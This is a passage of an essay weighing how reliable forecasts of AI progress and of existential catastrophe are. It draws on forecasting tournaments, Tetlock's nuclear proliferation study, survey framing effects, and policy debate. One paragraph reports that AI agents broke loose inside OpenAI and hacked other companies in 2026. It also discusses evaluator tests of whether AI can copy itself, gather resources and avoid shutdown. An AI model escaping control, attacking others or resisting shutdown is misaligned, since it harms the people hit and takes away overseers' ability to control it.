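Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the company heads promised within six months to arrive in 6 to 18 months.

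Todd included his own forecasts, made for the institute's standing panel on AI. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best AI score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

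The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent gave about 2054 as the date when AI would first solve a problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, the best forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

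Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he says they too have underestimated AI progress.

But Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. Forecasts of catastrophe concern AI's effects on the world rather than its test scores, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right that the world changes slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics in the thousand-year study relied on this assumption of slow change.

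Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI mainly get the timing of risk wrong. The sceptics put more risk in the twenty-second century than in this one, and their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450. If powerful AI arrives much sooner than they assumed, some of the risk they placed after 2100 belongs before it, though their total for the thousand years might not change. The recent record is therefore a reason to doubt how the less worried groups divide risk between this century and later ones, even if they are right about how dangerous AI is.

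Skill at predicting technology may also matter less as the forecast period gets longer. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the people with the best records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, while politics, the economy and culture will increasingly shape what happens. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions held up well, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Ord's hope for later centuries depends on moral and political change, and Shulman's depends partly on treaties that last. Even the best AI forecasters have a poor record on both subjects.

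### The questions set for 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change participants' minds about existential catastrophe by 2100. Some of what the two groups argued about is no longer in doubt. AI can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the concerned group, whose median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, looks closer to right so far about the speed of progress. But the study found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects would do little to change either group's estimate of the risk.

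One of the most useful questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies in 2026 showed some of this behaviour. That episode alone doesn't answer the question, because an independent evaluator must reach a conclusion about all three abilities.

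Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it came, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1% to about 1%. For their views to be consistent, the opposite answer should lower it only to

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 = 0.09%.

The sceptics would learn almost nothing from the answer they expect. A positive finding would cast serious doubt on their judgment about AI, but their new estimate would still be only about 1%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. Averaged over both possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

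Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. People may reasonably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, the agreement within each group is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

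Longer track records are rare. A review by Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, and that even precise ones can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant data. An exception comes from Philip Tetlock, who helped design the tournament. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers once the last ones came due in 2022.

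They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Both change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, so the questions were neither impossible nor trivial to forecast. The measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). For nuclear weapons, it is the chance that a randomly chosen country that acquired them had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The results below come from a later commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

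| Subject and group | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On nuclear proliferation, the specialists ranked countries almost as well over 25 years as over five, while the generalists lost more accuracy. On border changes, both groups lost accuracy over the longer period. In the commentary, Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious to everyone. A specialist can list the technical means and political motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for many different local reasons.

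The published averages can also be roughly compared with the base rate. Three of the 23 places listed (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons by the study's definition, a rate of 13%. Someone who knew that rate in advance and forecast 13% for every place would have had a Brier score of 0.113. The average 25-year forecasts were much more accurate, scoring about 0.029 for the specialists and 0.055 for the generalists, so both groups knew much more than the overall rate. The comparison somewhat overstates how accurate individual forecasters were, because averages tend to be more accurate than the forecasts behind them.

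The forecasts were also about right in total. The specialists' add up to 3.8 new nuclear powers and the generalists' to 4.0, and the true number was three. The specialists gave the 20 places that never acquired weapons an average probability of 8%, lower than the generalists' 12%, although Tetlock had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study. Their lower average is weak evidence against dismissing the tournament experts' higher extinction estimates as professional bias.

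Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in their study, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and rushed answers, and in the commentary they acknowledge that the specialists' success could be a fluke. How much that success shows also depends on how close history came to going differently. The specialists gave Iran an average 52% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed Iran alone wouldn't have erased their lead over the generalists, but the lead would have vanished quickly if Iran had set off a nuclear arms race across the Middle East.

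Forecasters of nuclear proliferation had evidence that nobody has for existential risk. They knew how many countries had built a bomb since 1945, and they could compare countries as different as Pakistan and Ireland. Human extinction has never happened, and there is no other humanity to compare with ours.

### From decades to centuries

Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, calls 25 years the medium term. In 1997 Tetlock also collected forecasts of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, the longest of which run until 2097. No comparable study has scored forecasts over a full century, and the last period in the thousand-year study is more than eight centuries long.

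Waiting would settle surprisingly little. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the tournament experts' 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 1%. If humanity is still here in 2100, her credence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.94) = 51.3%.

If the risk then stayed the same in every later period of that length, humanity would have to survive about 4,400 years before she could be 95% sure that the lower figure was right. The wider gap between the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is only slightly easier to test, since survival to 2100 would raise her confidence in the sceptics' figure from 50% to 55.5%.

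Without such feedback, forecasters can't learn from their mistakes. Reciprocal scoring rewards them only for agreeing with other people, and a prediction market can't pay anyone after extinction. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* calls the tournament's long-range results closer to opinion polls than to forecasts. That seems fair, though a poll of people who have studied a subject for years can still be worth reading.

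Estimating later risk given survival is also difficult because it requires a conditional forecast of what happens if humanity reaches 2100. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before he wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to study how much forecasts suffer when questions are conditional. Researchers can replay the same game many times, change one thing and see the whole range of outcomes. The same method could test forecasts hundreds of turns ahead, though skill at a game with fixed rules might not carry over to a world where people keep inventing new technologies.

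### Five percent or one in 30 million

Forecasts of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In the survey of the public that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times smaller.

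The lower answer is too low to be what respondents really believed. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets alone at one in a million over a century, which is one of the smallest risks in his table. A figure of 1 in 30 million for all causes combined is less than a twentieth of that. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and took their cue from the question. A percentage scale encourages whole numbers, and 1% looks like a very small answer. When people see a list of rare events, they may assume the answer belongs somewhere among them. The researchers changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

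People who know the subject probably change their estimates less readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised an estimate and 20% lowered theirs. Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

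Firm opinions can still be inaccurate. The concerned group and the sceptics also held firm, even though their estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

The percentage scale may distort estimates of later risk more than estimates of near-term risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% this century and 0.05% in some later period may round the second number up to 1%. The concerned group's median for the years 2200 to 3023 is exactly 1%. If several members rounded up, they expect later centuries to be even safer than their answers suggest. Asking for odds and giving examples of rare events could instead make the estimates too low.

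### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that because of problems like these, the numbers should not be used in public policy. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify such a probability. Insurers count past cases, but nothing similar enough to an AI catastrophe has happened. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a track record, but nobody has one for events of this kind.

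They also argue that success on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at judging very rare events, since the usual scores barely worsen when people exaggerate the chances of such events. The arithmetic supports this. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, this hundredfold error adds only about 0.0001 to her expected Brier score. By comparison, answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25, so a person could exaggerate every small risk a hundredfold and still rank among the best forecasters.

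Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on intuition doesn't qualify. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and they don't conclude that the risk is zero.

Karger's case for forecasts is a good reply to part of this. He told Rodriguez and Harris that officials who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Their decisions still imply an estimate. If a safety measure costs *C* and a catastrophe would cost *L*, the measure is worth taking when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than *C*/*L*. A government that weighs costs and benefits and rejects the measure has in effect judged the reduction to be smaller than that. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it.

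The claim that personal judgment has no relevant track record is also a little too strong. Every country's path to a nuclear weapon is unique in some way, and Tetlock's specialists still made good forecasts over 25 years. But they had partly similar cases to learn from, and the cases available for a machine that outthinks everybody are much less similar.

Another answer is that policy may not need an accurate number. One of the sceptics in the thousand-year study wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance. That is probably right for many measures. But the public survey raises doubts that cover a much wider range. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Those risks call for different policies, so this answer works only for someone who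 already has grounds to rule out the very low figures.

Sarma and colleagues take a middle position in their review for RAND. They accept that too few AI forecasts have been settled to show who is well calibrated, and they advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than as exact estimates to plan around. Similarly, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The review also recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% estimate alone whether anything she does would help.

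That approach suits measures that are useful in many futures, such as emergency plans and independent testing of AI systems. It is less help in deciding on a long ban on advanced AI, because whether the ban would be worth the benefits it gave up depends on how great the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability matters here and that nobody knows it well. Their objection is even stronger for later centuries, because forecasters know neither the technology nor the institutions that would have to control it.

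### Comparing two periods

Some errors cancel out when we compare one person's risk estimates for two periods. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% for this century and 2% for the next, and both answers are ten times too high. The corrected figures are 2% and 0.2%, so the risk still falls by a factor of ten. People who disagree about how fragile the world is, or about how broadly to read "existential catastrophe", could be wrong about every level of risk and still give useful information about how they expect it to change.

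The cancellation fails if forecasters pay too little attention to the length of a period. Tetlock and colleagues explain that a constant yearly risk of *f* adds up to 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* years, so a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century. Many people adjust far too little, and the paper gives the example of a forecaster who answers 50% for 5 years, 60% for 10 and 60% for 25. Taken literally, her answers imply an annual risk of 12.9% for the first five years, 4.4% for the next five and zero for the last fifteen. She appears to expect a time of perils, but she may only have failed to adjust for the longer periods.

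Asking about each period separately solves only part of the problem. A forecaster who ignores the length of a period might give 3% to one of 100 years and 3% to one of 800, which makes the second look eight times safer per year. Comparisons are therefore most trustworthy between separate periods of about the same length. The concerned group's estimate falls from 35% for the 77 years before 2100 to 3% for the following hundred, and ignoring length can't explain a drop that large. The sceptics' rise from 7.6% to 12% is less reliable, because the second period is 30% longer and most of the first figure comes from low well-being.

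The later fall in annual risk is even less reliable. The forecasters gave 12% to the twenty-second century and 20% to the following 823 years, so their annual risk drops by three quarters. A forecaster who saw a constant danger but barely adjusted for the length of each period might give almost the same answers. Rates calculated from a median year of extinction are less reliable still, because they combine a question about a probability with a question about a date. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift forecasts of AI's arrival date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

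Even a sound comparison only describes what a person believes, and nobody has shown that such beliefs about timing are accurate. The AUC scores show that Tetlock's specialists could tell which countries were more dangerous, but not whether they could tell which decades were. His data might allow a first test, because each forecaster gave figures for 5, 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so forecasters who in 1997 put most of the risk in the early years should have done better than those who spread it evenly.

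The exact level of later risk is the least reliable figure, and some arguments depend on it. In Thorstad's model, surviving this century is worth 50 centuries if the later risk is 2% per century, but 1,000 if it is 0.1%. A forecaster who is sure only that later centuries will be safer than this one can tell that preventing a catastrophe now is worth more than under constant risk, but not whether it is worth twice or a hundred times as much.
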